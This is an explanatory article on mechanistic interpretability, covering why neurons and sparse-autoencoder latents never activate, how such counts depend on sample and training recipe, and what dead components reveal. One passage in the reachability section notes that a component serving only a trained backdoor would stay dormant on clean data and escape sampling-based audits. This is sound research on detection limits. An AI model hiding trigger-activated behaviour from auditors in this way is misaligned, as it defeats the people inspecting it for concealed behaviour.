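# What can be claimed about model components that are never observed to activate

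## What does it mean to say that a component never activates?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its behavior. Researchers divide the network into small units, run a large body of text through it, and infer each unit's role from the inputs that make it respond. For example, a unit that responds only to French text probably has something to do with French.

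A component is any unit of a model that researchers can pick out and study separately. Many components never respond to anything in the text used to test them. Some may be leftovers of training with no role at all. Others may respond to an input that nobody has tried, and in the worst case that input would trigger a behaviour that someone deliberately hid in the model. What researchers can claim about such components depends partly on how neural networks come to contain them, and partly on the older question of how much one can conclude from not having seen something.

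### Neurons

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it holds a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, and every layer reads that list and adds something to it. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the stream at any layer as the sum of the numbers that first stood for the token and everything the layers up to that point have added.

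Some of these blocks, the attention blocks, carry information from one token to another. The rest work on one token at a time, and they contain the neurons. Such a block goes by the name of multi-layer perceptron (MLP) or feed-forward network, and in its original form it computes

$$\Delta h = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

where $h$ is the residual stream at one token and $\Delta h$ is what the block adds to it. Each neuron has one row of $W_1$ and one column of $W_2$. Multiplying $h$ by the row and adding the neuron's entry of $b_1$ gives a single number, the pre-activation. The function $\sigma$ turns that number into the neuron's activation. The neuron's column of $W_2$, scaled by the activation, then goes into the residual stream.

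In the original transformer, the architecture behind most of today's language models, $\sigma$ was the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into exactly zero. A neuron with a pre-activation of 2 is active, while one with a pre-activation of −2 outputs zero and adds nothing. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) studied Meta's OPT models, which use ReLU, so "activated" could mean non-zero there.

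### When zero is only approximate

Most current models do not use ReLU. *Ghost in the Kernel* (2026) reports that GPT-2 and GPT-3 used GELU, defined as $z\,\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. SiLU is similar but multiplies $z$ by a logistic function instead. Both look like ReLU with the corner rounded off. They dip slightly below zero for negative $z$, then approach zero without reaching it as $z$ becomes more negative.

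Newer models add a gate. *Prox* (2026) names SwiGLU as the most widely adopted version, with Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral among its users, and gives it as

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \big(xW_{\mathrm{up}} \odot \mathrm{SiLU}(xW_{\mathrm{gate}})\big)W_{\mathrm{down}}$$

The block computes two numbers for each neuron from the same input, applies SiLU to one, and multiplies the result by the other ($\odot$ means entrywise multiplication). The product is hardly ever exactly zero, so almost no neuron in such a model could count as dead by the ReLU standard.

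In *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, Singh and Sajjad (2025) called a neuron in a GELU or SiLU model dead if its activation stayed between −0.1 and 0.1 across the whole dataset. For OPT-6.7B, they required the activation to be exactly zero throughout. In the first layer, they found that 23% of neurons were dead in OPT-6.7B and 21.5% in Phi-2, which uses GELU. Llama-2-7B, which uses SiLU, had 0.05%, and the two Qwen models had none.

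However, the band treats the two smooth functions differently. GELU's output returns to the band once $z$ falls below about −1.5, but SiLU's returns only below about −3.5, so part of the gap between Phi-2 and Llama-2 may come from the measure. The band also applies only to the output of the activation function, which a gated neuron multiplies by a second factor. A gate value of 0.05 times an up-value of 40 still gives 2. A neuron that is "dead" under a threshold may therefore have contributed a little to the model's output on every token, whereas a ReLU neuron that is dead on some text contributed nothing to the output on that text.

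### Latents

Neurons are often poor units for interpretation because one neuron can respond to unrelated inputs. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a direction in activation space that the model uses to represent something. The directions cannot all be perpendicular, but they can be nearly so, and each neuron then contributes to many of them. Barez and colleagues caution that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, and that neurons with mixed responses can arise without it.

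If features are directions, one can try to recover them. The usual instrument is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It takes a vector $x$ of activations from one place in the model and passes it through an encoder and then a decoder:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f + b_{\mathrm{pre}}$$

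The encoder is a bank of detectors, one for each entry in a large dictionary. Subtracting $b_{\mathrm{pre}}$ shifts the data towards zero. Each row of $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ then measures how far the shifted vector points in that row's direction, and the matching entry of $b_{\mathrm{enc}}$ sets the threshold for a nonzero output. If the row gives 3 and the bias is −4, the sum is −1 and ReLU returns zero. Each dictionary entry also has its own column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, which is a direction too. The decoder approximates $x$ by adding these columns together, each weighted by its entry in $f$.

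Training minimises $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\|f\|_1$. The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second penalises total activation, which keeps most entries of $f$ at zero on any given input. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao et al., 2024) replaces the second term with TopK, a design that keeps only the $k$ largest pre-activations.

OpenAI's paper calls the dictionary's entries latents. Anthropic's papers call them features, which blurs the difference between an entry in the dictionary and a direction the model uses. "Latent" is the better word, since an entry is only a candidate for a feature. A latent is active when its value in $f$ is above zero. In a TopK SAE, this requires its pre-activation to be positive and among the $k$ largest. A latent can fail either condition, and Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and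 Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, call the two failures "dead-by-ReLU" and "dead-by-TopK".

### Dead in which sample?

Researchers call a component dead when it never activates in a stated sample, which does not show that it cannot activate. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet and counted a latent as dead if it was not active over 10 million tokens. Gao and colleagues adopted that definition for their work on GPT-4. Voita and colleagues studied neurons using over 20 million tokens from sources as varied as Wikipedia, program code and medical abstracts. For Google's Gemma-2, *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) reports a figure for latents that no input in a fixed dataset activates.

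| Count | Components | Sample | Dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | latents, dictionary of 1 million | 10 million tokens | 2% |
| Templeton and colleagues | latents, dictionary of 4 million | 10 million tokens | 35% |
| Templeton and colleagues | latents, dictionary of 34 million | 10 million tokens | 65% |
| Gao and colleagues | latents, dictionary of 16 million | 10 million tokens | 7% |
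| Gao and colleagues | latents, training without countermeasures | 10 million tokens | up to 90% |
| Voita and colleagues | neurons, some layers of OPT-66B | over 20 million tokens | over 70% |
| *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* | latents, some Gemma-2 dictionaries | a fixed text dataset | up to 29% |

A dictionary can have a high percentage of dead latents and still have many live ones. Of Anthropic's three dictionaries, the largest has by far the highest share of dead latents but also the most live ones, at about 12 million, compared with roughly 2.7 million in the middle one and 1 million in the smallest.

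The ten-million convention is still in use. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) counts a latent as dead if the SAE selected it on none of the last 10,000,000 activations, and reports at most 3 dead out of 16,384 at any recorded checkpoint. Bricken and colleagues used a sample about ten times the usual size. They looked for latents that had not fired in 12,500 training steps, which is about 102 million activation vectors at 8,192 per step. Barez and colleagues suggest that a latent active on less than 0.01% of inputs may count as dead, and add that the threshold should change with the setting. Under that rule, a latent could activate 900 times in ten million tokens and still count as dead.

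The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda replicated the work of Bricken and colleagues on another small model, and their paper summarizes his results. Nanda found no dead latents in the dictionary, but more than half of them activated on fewer than one token in 10,000, which is the same 0.01%. So either none of the latents are dead or more than half are, depending on the definition.

Whether a component appears dead depends on which text is sampled as well as how much. While counting dead neurons, Voita and colleagues found some that activate only at the first few positions of a text. If a sample left out the openings of documents, these neurons would be counted as dead. Gao and colleagues also observed that in larger SAEs a growing proportion of latents stop activating partway through training, so a count of dead components applies to one checkpoint as well as one sample.

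"Dead" also has a meaning that has little to do with activations. *Aurora* (2026), a paper on optimizers (the algorithms that adjust a network's weights during training), defines a component as dead relative to the optimizer when it persistently receives weak gradients and small updates. The paper distinguishes this from being truly dead. A neuron that training hardly changes can still regularly output non-zero values.

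### Dead latents and dead neurons

The table includes both neurons and SAE latents. A neuron is part of the model. Its weights are present on every run, and the model's computation changes if an input activates it. A latent belongs to the SAE, which researchers build afterwards and can discard without changing the model. Finding that 65% of the latents in a dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet are dead therefore doesn't show that 65% of the model's own components are dead.

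*Explanations that Transfer* (2026), a study of medical text search, trained SAEs with 9,216 latents on Gemini text embeddings and counted a latent as dead if it fired on none of the training documents or queries. In one setting, 2,713 latents (29%) were dead on average. Adding a term to the SAE's training objective reduced that to 38 (0.4%) on the same embeddings.

Retraining an SAE can change which latents it has. According to Barez and colleagues, often fewer than half stay the same when researchers repeat the training from a different random start. The next run may not contain a particular dead latent, so it would be odd to treat that latent as a fact about the model.

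Still, the number of dead latents depends partly on the model. Simon and colleagues trained identical SAEs on different models and found almost no dead latents on GPT-2, but 72% on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structure. The difference came from the shape of the two models' activations. A large number of dead latents can therefore reflect a property of the model, though not necessarily a hidden feature.

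### Reachability and structure

Voita and colleagues leave open whether their dead neurons are "completely dead", meaning that nothing could ever activate them, or respond to patterns too rare to turn up in the data. This is a question about reachability, which is whether any input can activate the component. A component is dormant if it is dead in the sample but some other input activates it, and unreachable if no input can. "Input" here means something the model can receive, such as a text. A researcher can always write down a vector that would activate a given latent, but there may be no text that makes the model produce that vector.

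Whether a component is reachable does not determine whether training gave it structure, meaning that its weights reflect something the model represents or uses. A component has outgoing weights even if it never activates, and those weights may or may not have structure. If a component's presence or form comes only from the training procedure, it is an artifact. A component with an activation count of zero could be reachable or unreachable, and in either case it could have structure or be an artifact.

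Some dead components are dormant and have structure. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, researchers guessed the likely subjects of dead Gemma-2 latents from the latents' effects on the model's output. Prompts built on those guesses activated some of the latents, and the revived latents were often easy to interpret. A component that served only a backdoor would also be dormant. A backdoor is a behaviour that someone trains into a model to appear only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a rare word or a date. On inputs without the trigger, which researchers call clean data, such a component would stay at zero, however large the sample. Only experiments can show whether real backdoors have components that serve nothing else.

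A component can also be reachable but encode nothing. Bricken and colleagues found a large group of latents that activate on roughly one token in ten million, so rarely that a sample of the usual size could easily miss any one of them. Almost none were interpretable, and they judged the group to be an artifact of SAE training. In Nanda's replication, however, nearly all the rare latents shared a single encoder direction, which appeared again when Nanda trained with different random seeds. This suggested that the direction was a real property of the model, though Nanda could not work out what it meant. If it is a real property, the group does have some structure, and the example belongs with the dormant latents of Gemma-2.

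The best example of a component that is both unreachable and empty comes from Simon and colleagues. In some models, a few dimensions of the activation vector hold a large, nearly constant value. Suppose one dimension stays near 1,000 on every input while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. If a latent's random starting weight on that dimension is −0.01, the dimension contributes about −10 every time, and the others cannot make up the difference. The latent never activates, so it receives no gradient, and its encoder weights stay as random as they were at the start. Even here, "unreachable" is an inference from geometry. The calculation assumes that the varying part follows a bell curve, and Simon and colleagues note that real activations sometimes have more extreme values, which occasionally activate a latent that should never activate according to the formula.

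The remaining combination, unreachable but with structure, is the hardest to document. Simon and colleagues describe "collateral death", in which the activations of live latents shrink early in training and some latents fall below zero and stop responding. These latents were active and being trained until then, so their weights keep whatever they had learned. Nobody has shown that no text could activate them, so the example is only approximate. An exact example is easy to construct by lowering the bias of a working ReLU neuron by a million. Its outgoing weights stay the same, but no text will ever activate it.

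## Why do dictionary features go dead, and are they artifacts?

Gradient descent trains an SAE by adjusting each weight slightly after each batch of activations, in the direction that lowers the loss. If a latent is inactive on the whole batch, no small change to its weights lowers the loss, because the latent would stay inactive and still add nothing to the reconstruction.

The algebra is short. Let $w_i$ be latent $i$'s encoder row, $d_i$ its decoder column, $z_i$ its pre-activation and $f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_i)$ its activation. On one input $x$, the gradients of the loss $L$ are

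$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial f_i}\,\mathrm{ReLU}'(z_i)\,(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial d_i} = -2 f_i\,(x - \hat{x})$$

The slope $\mathrm{ReLU}'(z_i)$ is zero for a negative pre-activation, so the first gradient is zero. The second is zero because $f_i$ is zero. In a TopK SAE, both gradients are also zero for a latent whose pre-activation is positive but not among the $k$ largest, because the SAE sets its output to zero. A dead latent therefore keeps the weights it had when it died. It can activate again only if something else in the SAE changes, such as the shared bias $b_{\mathrm{pre}}$ or the other latents.

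This explains why dead latents stay dead, but not why they die, or why identical SAEs had almost no dead latents on GPT-2 but 72% on AlphaFold3.

### A constant shift and a varying signal

Simon and colleagues expected to find that something went wrong during training. Instead, in the worst-affected models, most latents were dead before training began. To see why, split each activation vector $x$ into the mean $\mu$ over all inputs and the deviation from that mean. The SAE's biases start at zero, so the pre-activation of latent $i$ is

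$$z_i = w_i \cdot \mu + w_i \cdot (x - \mu)$$

The first term, the shift, is the same for every input. The second, the signal, depends on what the input contains. If a latent's shift is −10 and its signal never exceeds 4, the latent cannot activate. How often this happens depends on the ratio

$$\gamma = \frac{\|\mu\|}{\|\sigma\|}$$

where $\sigma$ lists the standard deviation of each dimension and $\|\cdot\|$ is the length of a vector. A large $\gamma$ means that the activations sit far from zero compared with how much they vary. In the examples that Simon and colleagues illustrate, GPT-2 has a $\gamma$ below 1 and AlphaFold3 has one of about 15.

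The expected share of dead latents follows from $\gamma$ alone. Encoder rows start as random directions of length 1. In a space of $d$ dimensions, their shifts follow roughly a normal distribution with standard deviation $\|\mu\|/\sqrt{d}$, and their signals one with standard deviation $\|\sigma\|/\sqrt{d}$. Over $N$ inputs, the largest signal that a latent receives is about $C$ standard deviations, where $C = \Phi^{-1}(1 - 1/N)$ and $\Phi$ is again the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. For 100,000 inputs, $C$ is 4.26. A latent is dead if its shift is so negative that even this largest signal cannot lift it above zero, which gives

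$$P(\text{dead-by-ReLU}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{-C}{\gamma}\right)$$

The number of dimensions cancels out, so one formula can cover models of very different widths.

In a TopK SAE, a latent must also rank among the $k$ largest of $n$ on at least one input. When $\gamma$ is large, the latents' shifts differ by much more than any signal can add, and nearly the same $k$ latents come out on top every time. The bar is then about $t_k = \Phi^{-1}(1 - k/n)$ standard deviations above the average shift. Putting it in place of zero gives

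$$P(\text{dead-by-TopK}) \approx \Phi\!\left(t_k - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

Suppose that $\gamma = 15$ and that there are 100,000 inputs and a dictionary of 8,192 latents, of which 64 may be active at once. Then $C/\gamma$ is 0.284, and $\Phi(-0.284)$ is about 0.39, so 39% of latents never rise above zero. Since 64 out of 8,192 is 0.78%, $t_k$ is 2.42, and $\Phi(2.42 - 0.284)$ is about 0.98, so about 98% of latents never become active. This includes the 39%, because a latent that never rises above zero never exceeds a higher threshold either. The other dead latents, just under 60% of the dictionary, rise above zero on some input but never rank high enough to become active. About 130 latents remain alive.

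| $\gamma$ | Never above zero | Never among the top 64 of 8,192 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | approximation not valid |
| 5 | 20% | 94% |
| 15 | 39% | 98% |
| 30 | 44% | 99% |
| limit as $\gamma$ grows | 50% | 99.2% |

In the limit, whether a ReLU latent activates depends only on the sign of its shift, and a random direction is as likely to point towards the mean as away from it. With TopK, only the 64 latents with the largest shifts activate.

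Looking at more text would hardly change these numbers. Increasing the sample from 100,000 inputs to the conventional ten million raises $C$ from 4.26 to about 5.2, which lowers the predicted 39% only to 36%. In a large enough sample, a latent for a rare topic will probably activate, but one with a large negative shift almost certainly won't.

### Does the prediction hold for real models?

Simon and colleagues first trained SAEs on synthetic activations in which they controlled the size of one constant dimension. The number of dead latents rose with every increase in $\gamma$. They then measured untrained SAEs on 454 model-layer combinations from 19 models of language, images, proteins and DNA. The rank correlation between $\gamma$ and the share of dead latents was 0.82 for death by ReLU and 0.89 for death by TopK.

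The formula's predicted percentages are too high in some layers, which a rank correlation cannot show. Layers of the protein models ESM3 and ESM2-650M had 5–15% fewer latents dead by ReLU than the formula predicts. The formula assumes that signals follow a bell curve and that the largest are about 4.3 standard deviations, but in one ESM3 layer the largest signals typically reached 8. Simon and colleagues also rescale each token's activation vector before computing $\gamma$. Without that step, layers of the vision model DINOv3-7B with higher $\gamma$ appear to have *fewer* dead latents.

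The best evidence that the offset causes the deaths is that removing it prevents most of them. If $b_{\mathrm{pre}}$ starts at the centre of the activations instead of at zero, the shift disappears for every latent. This change alone cut the share of latents dead at initialization from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3, and from 83% to almost none on ESM3.

The choice of centre affects how many latents are dead, because a few extreme tokens can pull the ordinary mean away from where most activations lie. In one layer of DINOv3-B, centring on the ordinary mean raised the share of dead latents from 58% to 92%. Centring on the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the activations, reduced the share to zero.

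Centering is not always enough. On the DNA model Evo1, it left 73% of latents dead at initialization. Evo1's activations vary along 4,096 principal components, but 4 of these directions account for 99% of the variance. Latents that happen to align with those 4 therefore rank highest on nearly every input. Rescaling the activations so that they vary equally in all directions eliminated these dead latents too.

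Centring also changed which concepts the trained SAE captured. On ESM3, a centred SAE with 2,048 latents had a latent for 100 of 187 known biological concepts, while an uncentred SAE four times the size had one for only 73. Both used the same activations, so the difference comes from the SAEs and not the protein model. A dictionary full of dead latents can therefore miss features that the model has, even if the dead latents contain nothing. I expect these missed features to be a more serious problem than the dead latents for someone searching a model for a particular feature.

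### Reviving latents during training

An SAE that starts uncentred could in principle learn the offset, since $b_{\mathrm{pre}}$ is trainable, but in practice this takes too long. On synthetic activations with a $\gamma$ of 30 or more, 75–90% of latents were still dead after two million training steps. On AlphaFold3, ESM3 and the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, the bias had covered less than 0.3% of the distance to the mean after 100,000 steps. When Simon and colleagues froze the bias, the latents dead by ReLU never recovered. Latents dead by TopK recover more easily, because the activation needed to rank in the top $k$ falls as the live latents' activations shrink during training. In the synthetic runs with a $\gamma$ of 20, most of these latents revived within about 200,000 steps.

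Researchers have several ways to speed this up. In resampling, Bricken and colleagues periodically reset the encoder weights of latents that had not fired in many steps, so that the weights matched inputs the SAE was reconstructing badly. Ghost gradients leave the weights in place and supply an artificial gradient from a second reconstruction built out of the dead latents. The AuxK loss of Gao and colleagues takes the dead latents with the largest pre-activations and measures how well they reconstruct the error left by the live latents. They combined it with an encoder that starts as the transpose of the decoder, and only 7% of the latents in their largest dictionary were dead.

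These methods revive some dead latents better than others. AuxK applies ReLU before reconstructing, so a latent with a negative pre-activation gets no gradient from it. Simon and colleagues found that AuxK helped mainly by keeping the pre-activations of latents that were dead because TopK did not select them from falling below zero. Ghost gradients reach negative pre-activations, but their size depends on the exponential of the pre-activation, and at −10 that factor is about 0.00005. Resampling should avoid this problem because it discards the old weights.

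The choice of training recipe doesn't change the activations of the model under study, but a dictionary slot that is dead under one recipe can hold a useful latent under another. When Simon and colleagues trained SAEs on one layer of ESM3, about 75% of latents ended up dead without any countermeasure, about 25% with AuxK, and almost none with centering. A particular latent's death is therefore poor evidence about which features the model has.

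Reviving a dead latent through resampling or AuxK does not show what, if anything, it could detect before, because both methods change its weights. Resampling overwrites them, and AuxK moves them towards whatever the live latents have missed. If the revived latent responds to French legal terms, that shows what the new weights detect. Finding a prompt that activates the dead latent with its weights unchanged would be more informative.

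A latent that was dead by ReLU at the first step and never recovered can fairly be called an artifact, because its weights are still the random numbers it started with. The model affects how many such latents a dictionary has, through $\mu$ and $\sigma$, but not the weights of any of them.

### Latents that die after training begins

Other latents are alive at initialization and die during training. Simon and colleagues trained a centred ReLU SAE on Stable Diffusion 3.5 that had no dead latents at initialization, but a strong sparsity penalty then killed about 80% of them. A high learning rate can also kill latents, because one oversized step may push a latent below zero on every input. Simon and colleagues also describe a problem that earlier work traced to Adam, a common optimizer that keeps running averages of past gradients. If a latent stays inactive for a long time, its averages go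 stale, and the update when it next activates can be large enough to kill it again.

A latent that dies this way received gradients first, so its weights may record something about the activations. That makes this group more interesting to anyone who suspects that dead latents hide something, but it is hard to tell how large the group is. Simon and colleagues describe collateral deaths during training on Stable Diffusion 3.5, but in one stretch most of these were latents that had already been dead and were active at most briefly before dying by ReLU. The share of latents dead by TopK fell by 79 percentage points during that stretch, while the share dead by ReLU rose by 76. At least 79% of the latents were therefore dead when it began and at most 21% were alive, so at least 55 of the 76 points came from latents that were already dead.

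Death during training may matter more for large language models than the geometry at initialization. Simon and colleagues trained SAEs without dead latents on every language model they tried, but their dictionaries had only 8,192 latents. In Anthropic's dictionary of 34 million latents for Claude 3 Sonnet, 65% were dead. Gao and colleagues also saw latents die partway through training in larger SAEs, which points to causes other than the starting offset. The formulas for $\gamma$ are therefore not enough to establish why latents died in dictionaries of that size.

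### Latents that almost never fire

Nanda's replication of the work by Bricken and colleagues is the main reason to hesitate before dismissing inactive latents as noise. About 60% of the latents in its dictionary were ultra-rare, meaning that they fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. Almost all of their encoder directions had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the group's average, where 1 means that two directions are identical. Two random directions in that 2,048-dimensional space would typically have a similarity of about 0.02 in absolute value, so training must have moved these latents away from their random initialization. The average direction was also nearly the same in two SAEs trained from different random seeds, with a similarity of 0.96.

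Nanda took the direction's recurrence in both runs as a sign of something true about the model. The recurrence rules out the random starting weights as the source of the direction, but the training procedure was the same in both runs and could still be the source. The sparsity penalty pushes latents that contribute little to stop activating, and the change that stops one such latent from activating on most inputs may well do the same to the others. These latents would then converge on one direction, determined by the overall shape of the activations, without that direction representing anything.

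Two further results favour this reading. The decoder columns of the rare latents pointed in many different directions, so they did not share an effect on the reconstruction, and leaving these latents out made the reconstruction only slightly worse. Nanda also retrained the SAE with its weights forced to be perpendicular to the shared direction, and a new group of ultra-rare latents appeared, clustered around a new direction. If the first group had existed to represent one particular feature, blocking that direction should have prevented such a group from forming. More likely, the training recipe produces the group and the model's activations determine which direction it clusters around.

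The true features of real models are unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built artificial activations from 16,384 known features. They trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on these activations and looked for dead latents over a million samples. Two TopK variants had many dead latents when limited to about 15 active latents per sample, even with an auxiliary loss to revive them. These "dead" latents still fired occasionally, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso interpret as a sign that the SAEs had settled into poor solutions.

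Unlike in real models, the frequency of each feature in the benchmark is set in advance. The rarest features appear about once in 2,000 samples, or 500 times in a million. A latent that detected most instances of any one of them would fire hundreds of times in a million samples, so the nearly dead latents were not reliable detectors of rare features. This weakens the idea that rare firing indicates a rare concept, but only for artificial data with no features rarer than these.

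A low count of dead latents does not show that an SAE is good either. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose their active latents one at a time, had no dead latents in any setting on the benchmark but recovered the true features poorly. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of increasing size, had the worst problem with dead latents but recovered the features best overall.

### Telling an artifact from structure

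If a dead latent's weights are identical to their starting values, the latent never learned anything. Checking this requires the initial weights, which someone who downloads a finished SAE may not have. Simon and colleagues did a similar check on synthetic data by tracking each latent's largest pre-activation throughout training. With the bias frozen, this value stayed flat for the latents that started out dead by ReLU.

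A latent that has moved only slightly from its random starting point is harder to interpret than one that hasn't moved at all. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found that most of an SAE's decoder directions were still close to their starting points after 5% of training, when the SAE already explained 80% of the variance in the activations, compared with 86% at the end. Very few latents in their fully trained SAEs were dead. A latent can evidently be active and help with reconstruction while staying near where it started, so closeness to the initial weights does not show that a latent is left over from initialization.

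Nanda tested whether the ultra-rare latents recurred across seeds. For fully dead latents, this test can mislead if it compares average directions. Latents dead by ReLU have random weights, but they all tilt slightly away from the mean $\mu$, which is why they are dead. Averaging thousands of them cancels most of the randomness and leaves the shared tilt. With the numbers of the worked example and AlphaFold3's 384 dimensions, the average dead directions of two unrelated SAEs would have a cosine similarity of roughly 0.9, even though no individual latent in one had a counterpart in the other. The test therefore has to compare individual latents. Even then, failure to recur is weak evidence that a latent is an artifact, since often fewer than half of all latents recur with a different seed.

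A more direct test of whether latents are artifacts is to delete part of the activation space and train a new SAE. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) applied this test to dense latents, which, unlike dead ones, fire on more than 10% of tokens. Many researchers had suspected that these were artifacts too. When the team deleted the subspace spanned by an SAE's dense latents from the activations of one layer of Gemma 2 2B, the new SAE had far fewer dense latents. Deleting the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents did not have this effect, and the result held for two dictionary sizes. The dense latents therefore depended on something in the model's activations.

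The test does not carry over easily to dead latents. In the worked example, about 3,200 latents are dead by ReLU. That many random directions would span all 384 of AlphaFold3's dimensions, so deleting their subspace would leave no activations to train on. Mean-centering is the nearest equivalent, since it removes one property of the activations and the dead latents largely disappear. By the logic of Sun and colleagues, dead latents would then also be reflections of the model. However, they reflect an offset that is the same on every input and so cannot be used to distinguish inputs.

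Comparing a latent with a random baseline tests whether it looks more meaningful than chance would produce. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs whose decoder directions had to stay close to random starting values. They then had a language model describe what each latent responded to and tested whether the description predicted its activations. The constrained SAEs scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) instead replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers and trained SAEs on the randomized models. In many settings, they got interpretability scores similar to those for the trained models.

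The latents still differed in what they responded to. On the randomized models, they tended to fire on one or a few specific tokens at every depth. On the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features. A measure like this is more useful than an interpretability score alone.

Korznikov and colleagues left dead latents out of their interpretability scores, and a method that describes latents by their activations can't describe one until it fires. If someone finds a prompt that activates a dead latent, and the latent then seems to have a clear meaning, the fair comparison is with random directions put through the same prompt search and scoring. If those also seem meaningful, the dead latent's apparent meaning is not evidence that training put it there.

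## Why do a network's own neurons go dead?

Dead neurons, unlike dead latents, are part of the model itself. Voita and colleagues counted them in OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. Their sample came partly from held-out portions of OPT's training data and included Reddit posts, mathematics problems, court opinions and proceedings of the European Parliament.

The dead neurons were all in the first half of the network. In OPT-66B, a layer with 70% dead neurons has about 25,800 of them, out of 36,864. Larger models had a higher share of dead neurons, and their remaining neurons activated less often.

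The layers with the most dead neurons were also the ones where live neurons activated least often. This could be because the dead neurons respond to patterns too rare to appear in the sample, since a fixed sample misses more neurons in a layer where activations are rare. It could also be because no input can activate the dead neurons, if whatever keeps the live neurons below zero most of the time keeps the dead ones there permanently.

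Most neurons that are inactive on a small sample activate on other inputs. In *Sharing Matters*, Wang, Haddow and colleagues (2024) gave the language model BLOOMZ-7B factual prompts in ten languages and looked at each neuron's output on the last token. Fewer than 10% of the neurons that were inactive in all ten languages on one prompt were inactive on every prompt in the test set. OPT's dead neurons stayed at zero through 20 million tokens, so any pattern that activates them must be much rarer.

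### Do early layers have too few concepts?

Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers have few concepts to represent relative to their number of neurons. These layers mostly deal with simple patterns such as particular words, so the model can give a pattern its own neuron and still have neurons left over. Later layers represent meanings, which are far more numerous, so they need all their neurons.

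In support of this explanation, they found 5,351 token detectors in OPT-66B. Each of these neurons activates at least 95% of the time when one of up to five specific tokens is present, and those tokens cause at least 95% of its activations. One responds to "school" and its variants. Larger models have more token detectors, as the explanation predicts.

Some dead neurons could be detectors for tokens that the sample lacked. OPT-66B's detectors cover over 10,000 of the roughly 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary, so one detector for each remaining token would account for about 40,000 dead neurons. But two layers in which 70% of neurons are dead already contain more than 51,000 dead neurons, so single-token detectors are unlikely to explain them all. Detectors for rare phrases could explain the rest.

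The OPT model with 350 million parameters doesn't fit this explanation, because it has no dead neurons although both smaller and larger versions do. Voita and colleagues point out that it applies layer normalization, a step that rescales activations, after each block instead of before it. Moving this step should not change how many simple patterns English contains. One model isn't enough to isolate the cause, but this exception suggests that the number of dead neurons depends on engineering choices as well as on the patterns in the language.

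*Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (Norton, 2026) gives a more direct reason for doubt. Norton trained small networks to play Atari games from features computed by fixed random layers, and counted the live neurons in the first trained layer. In an earlier study, Norton had used this count as a measure of the game's complexity. In the new experiments, subtracting the average screen from every Pong screen raised the number of live neurons from 3–6 to 59–63 out of 64. The subtraction changed the layer's input ratio $\gamma$, which Norton calls the offset, but did not make the game more complex, so Norton withdrew the earlier conclusion.

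A count of dead neurons is therefore poor evidence of how many concepts a layer represents. However, Norton's networks were small, and the layers before the one studied were frozen. When Norton trained the earlier layers too, those layers reduced the offset early in training. OPT's early layers were also trained, so a large offset is only a possible cause of its dead neurons.

### Neurons starved by the optimizer

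*Aurora* traces some dead neurons to Muon, an optimizer that several developers now use for large language models. Muon keeps a running average of recent gradients for each weight matrix, called the momentum. It decomposes the momentum into perpendicular directions of different sizes and then makes all the sizes equal:

$$M = U\Sigma V^\top, \qquad \Delta W = -\eta\,UV^\top$$

Here $M$ is the momentum, $\Sigma$ contains the sizes, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. Each row of the matrices that feed an MLP's neurons belongs to one neuron. The squared length of row $i$ of $U$ is neuron $i$'s leverage, $\ell_i$, which determines how large its update is.

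For $m$ neurons with $n$ inputs each, the leverages add up to $n$, so their average is $n/m$. If $m$ equals $n$, every neuron has a leverage of exactly 1. MLPs usually have several times more neurons than inputs, and then the leverages can differ. If row $i$ of the momentum has length at most $\epsilon$, then

$$\ell_i \le \frac{\epsilon^2}{\sigma_n^2}$$

where $\sigma_n$ is the smallest size in $\Sigma$. Suppose that a layer has 4,000 neurons and 1,000 inputs. The average leverage is 0.25, which corresponds to an update row of length 0.5. If $\sigma_n$ is 1, a neuron with a momentum row of length 0.01 gets an update row no longer than 0.01, or one-fiftieth of the typical length. The neuron hardly changes, so it still contributes little to the output and its next gradients are small too. Adam is less prone to this loop because it scales each weight's update by the size of that weight's own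 past gradients.

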